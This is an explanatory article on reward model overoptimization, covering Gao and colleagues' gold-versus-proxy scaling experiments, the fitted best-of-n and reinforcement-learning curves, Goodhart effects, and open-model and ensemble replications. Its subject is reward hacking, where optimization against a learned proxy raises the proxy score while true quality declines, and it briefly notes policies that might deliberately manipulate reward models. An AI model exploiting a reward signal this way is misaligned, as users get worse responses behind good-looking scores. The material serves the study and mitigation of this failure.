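# How reward model size and the amount of preference data change reward overoptimization

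## Proxy reward, gold reward and the experiment that measures the peak

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that arises when developers tune a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. At first, both the score and the responses improve. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once people turn it into a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in response quality for reward models of many sizes. Later work still builds on their measurements.

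Developers use a learned measure because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score for how good a response is. Finally, they trained the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn higher scores.

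### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from preference comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that labellers can often compare responses more easily and reliably than they can grade them numerically.

Getting from verdicts to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the version given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also a textbook, every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^r$, with $r$ the reward, gives

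$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%.

Training consists of making the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, start from a fine-tuned language model, attach a randomly initialized layer that outputs one number, and minimize the average of

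$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function in the formula above. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward. A model that gives both responses the same score pays $\ln 2$, about 0.693, on every comparison. One that puts the better response a point ahead pays 0.31, and one that puts it a point behind pays 1.31. The average over comparisons kept out of training is the validation loss, and a value near 0.693 means that the model has learned next to nothing.

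The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a raw score has no meaning on its own, and two reward models can give very different raw scores while ranking every pair the same way.

### Two ways of optimizing, and a distance

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged. The alternative is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely.

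Both methods move the distribution of responses away from the initial policy, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an initial policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, offers a way to picture the unit. Suppose one keeps sampling until a response falls into some chosen subset. The KL divergence of that procedure is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. One nat thus corresponds to insisting on something that happens 37% of the time, and ten nats to insisting on something that happens about once in 22,000 tries.

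For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement at all:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive the formula, we can assign each possible response its percentile $u$ in the proxy's ranking under the initial policy. A single sample's percentile is uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives the formula. Since the divergence grows logarithmically with n, each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

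The curves in this field use the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as their horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues chose it because KL behaves like a squared distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also gives a reason to expect gains to grow in proportion to $d$. It considers responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and proves that a policy at divergence $K$ from one that ignores rewards can gain at most $\sigma_R\sqrt{2K}$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_R d$. The proof bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma_R^2/2$ for every positive $t$ and then picks the $t$ that minimizes the bound. Even with a perfect score, each additional nat of divergence therefore adds less to the maximum gain.

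| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stopped at 12,500 because generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts already took roughly 700 GPU-hours.

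The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a policy that has only two equally likely outputs. The true divergence there never exceeds $\ln 2$, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, which is roughly true of long free-form answers but not of one-word answers. The error matters less when comparing two reward models, because the formula depends only on n, so two curves at the same $d$ always represent the same number of samples.

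Reinforcement learning has no such shortcut, so researchers use the policies themselves to estimate the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed many more nats than best-of-n both to reach the peak and to pass it, so they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across the two methods.

### A reward model in the place of people

Locating the peak requires measuring how good the responses really are. This is expensive with human judges, because detecting small differences in how often people prefer one policy's answers takes many labels, and fitting a curve means repeating the measurement at many points for many reward models. Gao and colleagues therefore used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the truth. They called it the gold reward model, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preference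 labels. The policy is optimized against the proxy reward with the aim of improving the gold reward.

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which was trained on human rankings. For prompts from the same project, a policy produced pairs of responses, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response was labeled better. The researchers generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way and held out 10% to compute validation losses, leaving 90,000 for training. The proxy reward models all used the GPT-3 architecture and ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers excluded two smaller proxies because they performed close to chance and did not fit the trend. In the main experiments, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

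Labelling was deterministic, so the response with the higher gold score was always preferred, however small the margin. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores and found the results noisier. Human annotators are much less consistent. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between them at 60 to 75%, so they reused the design with a quarter of the labels flipped. The number of comparisons in the original experiment is therefore probably lower than the number of human comparisons needed for the same effect.

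The PPO runs used no KL penalty, though such penalties are common. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, subtract a term proportional to $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$ from each reward, partly to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model saw in training. When Gao and colleagues tested a KL penalty, it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't change the gold reward, so in effect it stopped the run earlier. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

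For best-of-n, one large batch of samples per prompt is enough to draw the whole curve. When N samples are sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, the sample in position $i$ wins in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ groups of n. Weighting each sample's gold score by this fraction and summing over the samples gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n for any n up to N.

Since raw scores have no natural zero, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Because all-or-nothing labels don't show how confident the gold model was, they also rescaled the proxy scores to fit a validation set of graded labels. They made these adjustments after the runs. The adjustments cannot affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, and they probably made no difference to PPO.

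Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design measures the gap between a proxy and the gold reward model that supplies its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and gold models share errors that a human judge would catch, the experiment will understate the damage.

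### The rise and the fall

Both scores start at zero when plotted against $d$. The proxy reward rises almost linearly throughout. The gold reward rises more slowly, flattens, peaks and then declines, so a policy optimized hard enough loses part of its earlier gain in gold reward.

One prompt in the study asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 samples from the policy, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Scores on individual prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

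Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to optimization pushing responses outside the range covered by the proxy's training data, where the patterns it learned stop holding. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Noise alone would not cause the fall. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would partly favor lucky errors, but gold reward would keep rising, only more slowly than proxy reward. With equal variances, it would rise by an average of half a point for each point gained on the proxy.

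Evidence from human judges predates the synthetic experiment. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarization policies to varying degrees against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the summaries with reference ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization labellers liked them less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' judgments. The peak is therefore probably not just an artefact of using one model to judge another, although these data are far too sparse to fit a law.

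### Two formulas and one advance prediction

Gao and colleagues found that two coefficients suffice to describe each gold-reward curve. For best-of-n the formula is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gold reward relative to the initial policy. In both formulas, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ scales a loss that grows with distance. The loss grows faster in the best-of-n formula, where it is proportional to $d^2$, which is the KL divergence. The two methods have separate coefficients, and $\beta$ for one cannot be inferred from $\beta$ for the other.

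These formulas are empirical fits, chosen by trying candidates on the curves. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. None of the formulas the researchers tried fit the proxy reward satisfactorily.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve followed the prediction. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, although the sixtyfold increase in n raised $d$ by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

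The policy's own size seems to have little effect on where the peak lies. In Gao and colleagues' one comparison, a 6-billion-parameter policy began at a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, gained less from optimization, and peaked at almost the same divergence. The reward model matters more, because each one has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Developers can choose how many parameters the reward model has and how many comparisons it learns from.

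## How the two fitted coefficients set the height and position of the peak

A gold-reward curve peaks where further optimization stops increasing gold reward. Under the two fitted formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alone determine the peak's height and position.

### Where each curve turns

The best-of-n curve $R(d) = \alpha d - \beta d^2$ has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

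At the peak, the loss term cancels exactly half of the linear term's gain. Past the peak, the curve falls as steeply as it rose, so the gain reaches zero at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence.

The reinforcement-learning curve $R(d) = \alpha d - \beta d\log d$ has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so its peak satisfies

$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

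The gain disappears at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 2.7 times.

Readers of the original study can easily confuse the height and position of the best-of-n peak. Gao and colleagues plot the predicted maximum gold score for each reward model size, but their caption gives that maximum as $\alpha/(2\beta)$, which is the peak's position. The height is the position multiplied by $\alpha/2$, so the two are equal only when $\alpha = 2$. The 2023 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, has the same caption. It is safer to recompute the heights from the coefficients before reusing the plot, because the error could affect the plotted values as well as the caption.

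### An invented example

The coefficients below are invented to show how the formulas behave. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning have separate coefficients, so their rows should not be compared with each other.

| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $d^*$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 1.67 |
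| Best-of-n | 1.33 | 0.20 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 2.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 1.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.15 | 20.1 | 403 | 3.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.20 | 20.1 | 403 | 4.02 |

For both methods, the position of the peak depends only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter therefore moves the peak to the same place as raising $\alpha$ by a third, but raising $\alpha$ produces a higher peak than cutting $\beta$. In best-of-n, a 1% rise in $\alpha$ adds about 2% to the height, and a 1% fall in $\beta$ adds about 1%.

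In reinforcement learning, the effect of a small change in either coefficient depends on their ratio, $\alpha/\beta$. When the ratio is 3, a 1% rise in $\alpha$ moves the peak about 3% further out and makes it about 3% higher. A 1% fall in $\beta$ also moves the peak about 3% further out, but makes it only about 2% higher.

The reinforcement-learning peak moves so much because the logarithm grows slowly. In best-of-n, each extra unit of distance lowers the slope of the curve by $2\beta$, so the slope soon reaches zero even with a larger $\alpha$. In reinforcement learning, the slope drops by $\beta$ only when the distance grows by a factor of $e$. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ by 1 therefore multiplies the peak distance by 2.7 and the KL divergence by 7.4. A small error in the fitted ratio also causes a large error in the predicted peak.

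Best-of-n has its own exponential, in the number of samples. For large n, the KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, so the peak lies near

$$n^* \approx e\cdot\exp\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The peak is at about 1,400 samples per prompt in the first row of the table and about 180,000 in the second. If the ratio in the first row were off by up to 10%, the peak could be anywhere from about 430 to about 5,200 samples.

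*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar expression from a different starting point. It considers problems with right and wrong answers, whose proxy scores follow two normal distributions. Correct answers have the higher mean $\mu_c$, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, so with enough samples the best-scoring wrong answer overtakes the best-scoring correct one. This happens at roughly

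$$n^* = \exp\left[\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right].$$

When the means differ by 1, reducing the difference in standard deviations from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the crossover from about 3,000 samples to about 270,000. The formula is a first-order approximation and gives the crossover rather than the exact peak, but it produces the exponential of a squared ratio without using Gao and colleagues' fitted curve.

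### A peak beyond the largest n

Improving a reward model can therefore make its peak harder to observe. In the invented example, cutting $\beta$ by a quarter raises the peak by a third, but reaching it takes about 130 times as many samples. If an experiment stopped at 60,000 samples, the first model's curve would peak and decline, while the second's would still be rising.

The next table gives the largest ratio $\alpha/\beta$ at which the best-of-n formula puts the peak within a given number of samples.

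| Largest n | d at that n | Peak within range if $\alpha/\beta$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.58 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.9 |
| 12,500 | 2.90 | 5.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 6.3 |

Because the limit grows so slowly with n, a few more samples rarely settle whether a peak exists.

A cap on n also distorts comparisons between models. When two models' peaks both lie beyond the cap, each model's highest recorded score is $d_{\max}(\alpha - \beta d_{\max})$, where $d_{\max}$ is the distance at the cap, rather than its true peak height, $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At 1,000 samples, the second invented model scores 24% higher than the first, although its true peak is 33% higher.

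Someone who only wants good responses gives up little reward by stopping early. The best-of-n formula can be rewritten as $R(d) = R(d^*) - \beta(d-d^*)^2$, so the curve is nearly flat around its peak. The second model reaches 93% of its maximum gain at 1,000 samples and 99.7% at 60,000. With ordinary measurement noise, such a curve would appear to have leveled off.

The curve bends before it peaks, which gives some warning. Dividing the best-of-n formula by $d$ gives $R/d = \alpha - \beta d$, a straight line with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $-\beta$. The peak lies where $R/d$ has fallen to half its starting value. In the second model, $R/d$ drops from 1 to 0.64 by 1,000 samples, well before $R$ itself declines. The predicted position is still an extrapolation, because a peak at 180,000 samples would lie beyond the range in which Gao and colleagues tested their formula.

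In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument that does not depend on the formula. They consider two reward models whose rankings are equally informative about true reward except among the top fraction $\delta$ of responses. The models' best-of-n results can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ of the full range of true reward. If one model fails only on the top-ranked 1 in 100,000 responses, an experiment with 1,000 samples can show a difference of at most 1% of that range. Gui and colleagues conclude that a rising curve gives no assurance about larger n.

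In one of their simulations, they added noise from a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom to bounded true rewards. In theory, the average true reward must eventually return to its starting level, but it was still rising at n = 512, the largest value they tried.

Reinforcement learning can reach a distant peak more easily. Gao and colleagues observed that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Reaching a peak at a distance of 20 instead of 7.4 then takes about 2.7 times as many steps. A run can still end before its peak if developers stop it early or a KL penalty limits $d$.

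### Reading alpha as noise

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart effects. Regressional Goodhart is the loss from selecting on a noisy measure, since some of the selected cases score well only by chance. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the target.

The regressional effect has an exact formula in a simple case. Let $X$ be the gold reward of a random response and let $Z$ be independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The proxy reward is $P = X + Z$. Define

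$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

and consider the remainder $X - kP$. Its covariance with $P$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X) - k[\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)]$, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every value of $P$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid P] = kP.$$

Best-of-n selects responses by their proxy reward alone, so its average gain in gold reward is $k$ times its average gain in proxy reward. Because $k$ is a positive constant, noise of this kind makes the gold curve shallower but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward decline, so they concluded that either the noise breaks these assumptions or some other effect is involved.

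The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$. If this were the only kind of noise, the gold reward would too, with $k$ times the slope. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. For example, if the proxy gained 1.25 points per unit of distance and $\alpha$ were 1, $k$ would be 0.8, and the noise would have a quarter of the variance of the gold reward.

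This estimate is rough because a straight line fits the proxy scores poorly. The gap may also include more than random noise. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the proxy has learned to reward length. Selecting for length then picks some long answers that are no better. This is causal Goodhart in the taxonomy, and Gao and colleagues expect it to look much the same as noise in their data.

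For reinforcement learning, this reading has another weakness, which is that the split between noise and other errors depends partly on the unit used for KL divergence. Switching from nats to bits leaves the curve and its peak the same but changes the fitted ratio $\alpha/\beta$, for example from 3 to about 3.2. The ratio changes because the formula has no separate linear part that stays fixed when the unit changes.

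If true rewards are normally distributed, the bound that Aouad and colleagues proved limits the best-of-n $\alpha$ to about 1.4 standard deviations of those rewards, however good the reward model is. Once $\alpha$ is near this limit, most further improvement in the peak has to come from a smaller $\beta$.

### Reading beta as failure on unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues expect most of $\beta$ to come from extremal Goodhart, which here means the proxy's failure on responses unlike its training data. If so, a smaller $\beta$ means the reward model is more reliable on unfamiliar responses. This argument appears in the 2022 version of the paper, but the ICML version omits the discussion of extremal Goodhart and keeps only the discussion of $\alpha$.

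The distinction matters for developers who collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if training covers a total distance $d$ in $m$ equal rounds, with a new reward model in each. They assume that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. The gold reward is then

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log m).$$

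Retraining should recover $\beta d\log m$ of the loss and leave the $\alpha$ term unchanged. This fits the idea that new comparisons help with unfamiliar responses but do not remove ordinary noise. The authors did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

### When noise can cause a decline

The derivation above used normal noise that was independent of the gold reward. Dropping either condition can bring back the decline.

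The shape of the noise distribution determines how a very high proxy score is likely to arise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that grew into a research paper, gives an intuitive explanation. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Because extreme noise is so rare, a very high proxy score most likely combines fairly high noise with a fairly high true value. Extreme values are much less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, so a very high proxy score usually comes from extreme noise added to an average true value.

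The resulting paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), proves versions of both results. When the error is independent and has light enough tails, harder selection can raise true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. When the error's tails are sufficiently heavier than true value's, the average true value returns to its level before selection.

Independent noise cannot push best-of-n below that starting point, regardless of the noise's tails. A response with a higher true value always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given proxy score, so selection cannot favor worse responses on average. But the best-of-n formula goes negative once $d$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. If a measured curve clearly fell below zero, independent noise could not fully explain it.

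Noise that depends on the true reward can do more damage. Gui and colleagues simulated normal noise that was largest for the worst responses. In four of six settings, the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, and in the worst case it ended below random selection. A very high proxy score there most likely belonged to a bad response with a large error. In one of the four settings, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, so good average accuracy did not rule out a decline.

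Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They examined the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors are light-tailed too. They propose that optimizing for high error may activate features in the proxy that make responses worse. The evidence is indirect, because they measured scores rather than errors and did not have OpenAI's reward models, whose errors could be heavy-tailed.

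An experiment by Gui and colleagues supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs cause the damage. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and ranked them with several reward models. When one of these models, Tulu, was given both question and answer, the share of correct selections showed no clear decline. When it was given only the answer, the share peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers restored the usual conversation format with the question masked. The model still had no more information about the problem, so the unusual format seems to have caused the failure.

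## Larger reward models trained on the same data

A developer who wants a higher and later peak can train a larger pretrained language model on the comparisons they already have. Gao and colleagues tested this by increasing the proxy's size a thousandfold while keeping the policy, the 90,000 comparisons and the gold model fixed.

### From 3 million to 3 billion parameters

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Growing the proxy from 3 million to 30 million parameters changed $\beta$ about as much as growing it from 300 million to 3 billion. As the proxy grew, $\beta$ fell and the gold rewards improved.

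For reinforcement learning, the researchers could fit the curves well using the same $\alpha$ for every reward model. Only $\beta$ varied with size, and it also fell as the reward models got larger. They published the coefficients and predicted peaks only as plots, so any numerical peak height for a given size is an estimate from a graph.

At $d = 1$ the logarithm in $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ is zero, so $\alpha$ is the gold reward at a divergence of one nat. If reward models of all sizes share the same $\alpha$, a small one improves the policy as much as a large one over the first nat, and the curves separate only beyond it. This may be only roughly true, because one nat is close to the region where the formula breaks down. PPO runs often cover tens or hundreds of nats, where the differences in $\beta$ greatly affect the gold reward.

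An invented example shows how much. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 for every size, and $\beta$ falls by 0.02 with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | $\beta$ | $d^*$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.24 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.08 |
| 30 million | 0.22 | 5.6 | 32 | 1.24 |
| 300 million | 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 3 billion | 0.18 | 10.3 | 106 | 1.86 |

Each tenfold increase in reward model size raises the peak gold reward by more than the previous one, even though $\beta$ falls by the same amount each time. A logarithmic trend in the coefficient therefore doesn't imply a logarithmic trend in the peak. The difference between sizes also depends heavily on the KL divergence at which it is measured. At 9 nats, the largest model in the example gives a gold reward about 20% higher than the smallest. At 100 nats, its gold reward is almost four times as high,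 because the smallest model is by then far past its peak.

The trend cannot continue indefinitely in either direction. If $\beta$ kept falling along a straight line, it would reach zero, and a reward model of that size could never be overoptimized. A fit that ends at 3 billion parameters does not support that conclusion. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolation and expect that their laws may fail once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they considered beyond the models they tested.

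The trend did not hold for the smallest reward models. The two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters scored near chance despite training on the same 90,000 comparisons as the others, and the researchers left them out of the fits. A model that small apparently cannot learn the gold model's preferences from that much data, so the smooth trend describes only reward models above some minimum size. Excluding points that don't fit also makes a trend look cleaner, although the researchers had a reason for the exclusion besides the poor fit.

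When the researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to proxy rewards, the coefficients again changed smoothly with reward model size, and $\beta$ was much lower than for gold rewards. But the fits for both methods consistently underestimated proxy reward at large distances. Size trends in the gold reward are therefore more reliable than those in the gap between the two scores.

### Which way the peak moves

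One remark in the paper seems to contradict these results. Gao and colleagues write that they had expected larger policies to peak at a substantially earlier distance, "analogous to what we see when we scale the RM [reward model] size". A quick reader might conclude that larger reward models peak earlier. The ICML version contains the same remark.

The fitted coefficients rule that reading out. In reinforcement learning, the peak lies at $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so with a constant $\alpha$ and a falling $\beta$ it must move outward. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changes with size, but the peak height can be written as $\beta d^{*2}$, which gives

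$$d^* = \sqrt{\frac{R(d^*)}{\beta}}.$$

If the peak gets higher while $\beta$ falls, it must also come later, whatever happens to $\alpha$. Larger reward models therefore peak later under both methods.

With either a 12-million-parameter or a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the study's two policies peaked at almost the same divergence as each other. The larger policy might have been expected to peak earlier, since enlarging the policy makes the reward model relatively smaller, and smaller reward models do peak earlier. The peak thus seems to depend on the reward model's own size rather than its size relative to the policy, though two policy sizes are limited evidence for that.

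More recent evidence suggests that policy size still affects how high the peak is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines judges that write out their verdicts as text, across 16 combinations of judge size, policy size and whether the model used a "thinking" mode. It measures quality in gold Elo, a chess-style rating, fits the peak rating to the logarithms of both sizes, and finds a substantial association with each. This is weak evidence for a law, since the fit has six coefficients for 16 points and includes no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. The learned evaluator used for the ratings also selected the checkpoints, which may have inflated the peaks. Still, the finding is compatible with the earlier one, because Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies reached higher gold rewards overall.

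### A replication with open models

Gao and colleagues worked with OpenAI's private models and one set of prompts. They mention visually similar results on WebGPT, a project in which a model answers questions using a web browser, but give no numbers. In October 2023, Coste and colleagues ran a more independent check with models and data that anyone could download.

Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. The researchers made the proxies from Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters by replacing the output layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The resulting reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm, a project for simulating human feedback, had trained on human preferences.

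The researchers first fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 example answers, then had the gold model label pairs of responses, as in the original design. The full training set contained 46,000 prompts, and they trained each reward model on it for five epochs. They kept a version with clean labels as well as the version with a quarter of the labels flipped. The trained reward models picked the labelled winner in 60 to 75% of validation comparisons.

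With the data fixed at 46,000 prompts and a quarter of the labels flipped, larger reward models gave better gold rewards under best-of-n sampling, matching the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. The researchers averaged each curve over five reward models trained with different random seeds. They call the result a qualitative reproduction, which is appropriate because three sizes are too few to establish a logarithmic trend and they did not fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for comparison with the original coefficients.

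They also varied the amount of data while holding the reward model at 44 million parameters, again with a quarter of the labels flipped. Gold rewards rose with more data under both best-of-n and PPO. Under PPO, gold rewards averaged over three runs still fell as optimization continued.

The flipped labels made the data more realistic, but Coste and colleagues also found it difficult to observe overoptimization without them. With clean labels, many of their reward models may have had peaks beyond 12,500 samples, where the experiment stopped. The replication therefore gives more direct support for the claim that larger reward models raise gold reward than for the claim that they move the peak.

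Overoptimization also varies with the random seed. Among five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their seed, at least one showed no overoptimization under best-of-n while others did. A researcher who trains only one reward model per size could easily mistake the effect of a lucky seed for an effect of size. Averaging over five seeds reduces this risk, but the average curve can hide that only some of the models fail.

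Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reproduced the rise and fall with OPT, another family of open models. They used PPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. They tested only one proxy size, so their result confirms the shape of the curve but does not show how it changes with proxy size.

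### Several reward models of the same size

Coste and colleagues compared sizes mainly to see whether a larger reward model makes an ensemble unnecessary. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Theirs had five reward models trained on the same data, each with different starting values for the output layer and a different order of training examples.

They combined the scores in three ways. Mean optimization takes the average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, so a response does well only if every member rates it highly. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

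$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted versions showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. The average still showed some with noisy labels, since one member that badly overrates a response can pull the average up.

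The next table shows how often responses from the uncertainty-weighted ensemble had a higher gold score than responses from a single reward model of the same size. In every case, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The ranges are standard deviations across the five single models.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% ± 1.4 | 59.0% ± 3.7 |
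| 44 million | 58.2% ± 1.0 | 63.0% ± 3.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% ± 0.8 | 63.1% ± 3.2 |

The ensemble's advantage does not shrink as its reward models get larger. In best-of-n it is largest at 1.3 billion parameters, where even plain averaging wins 72.3% of the time. So a single large reward model still makes many errors that depend on its random seed, and adding four more models trained on the same data can correct a good share of them. Perhaps the larger models had enough capacity to memorize some of the flipped labels over five passes through the data, but the study did not test this.

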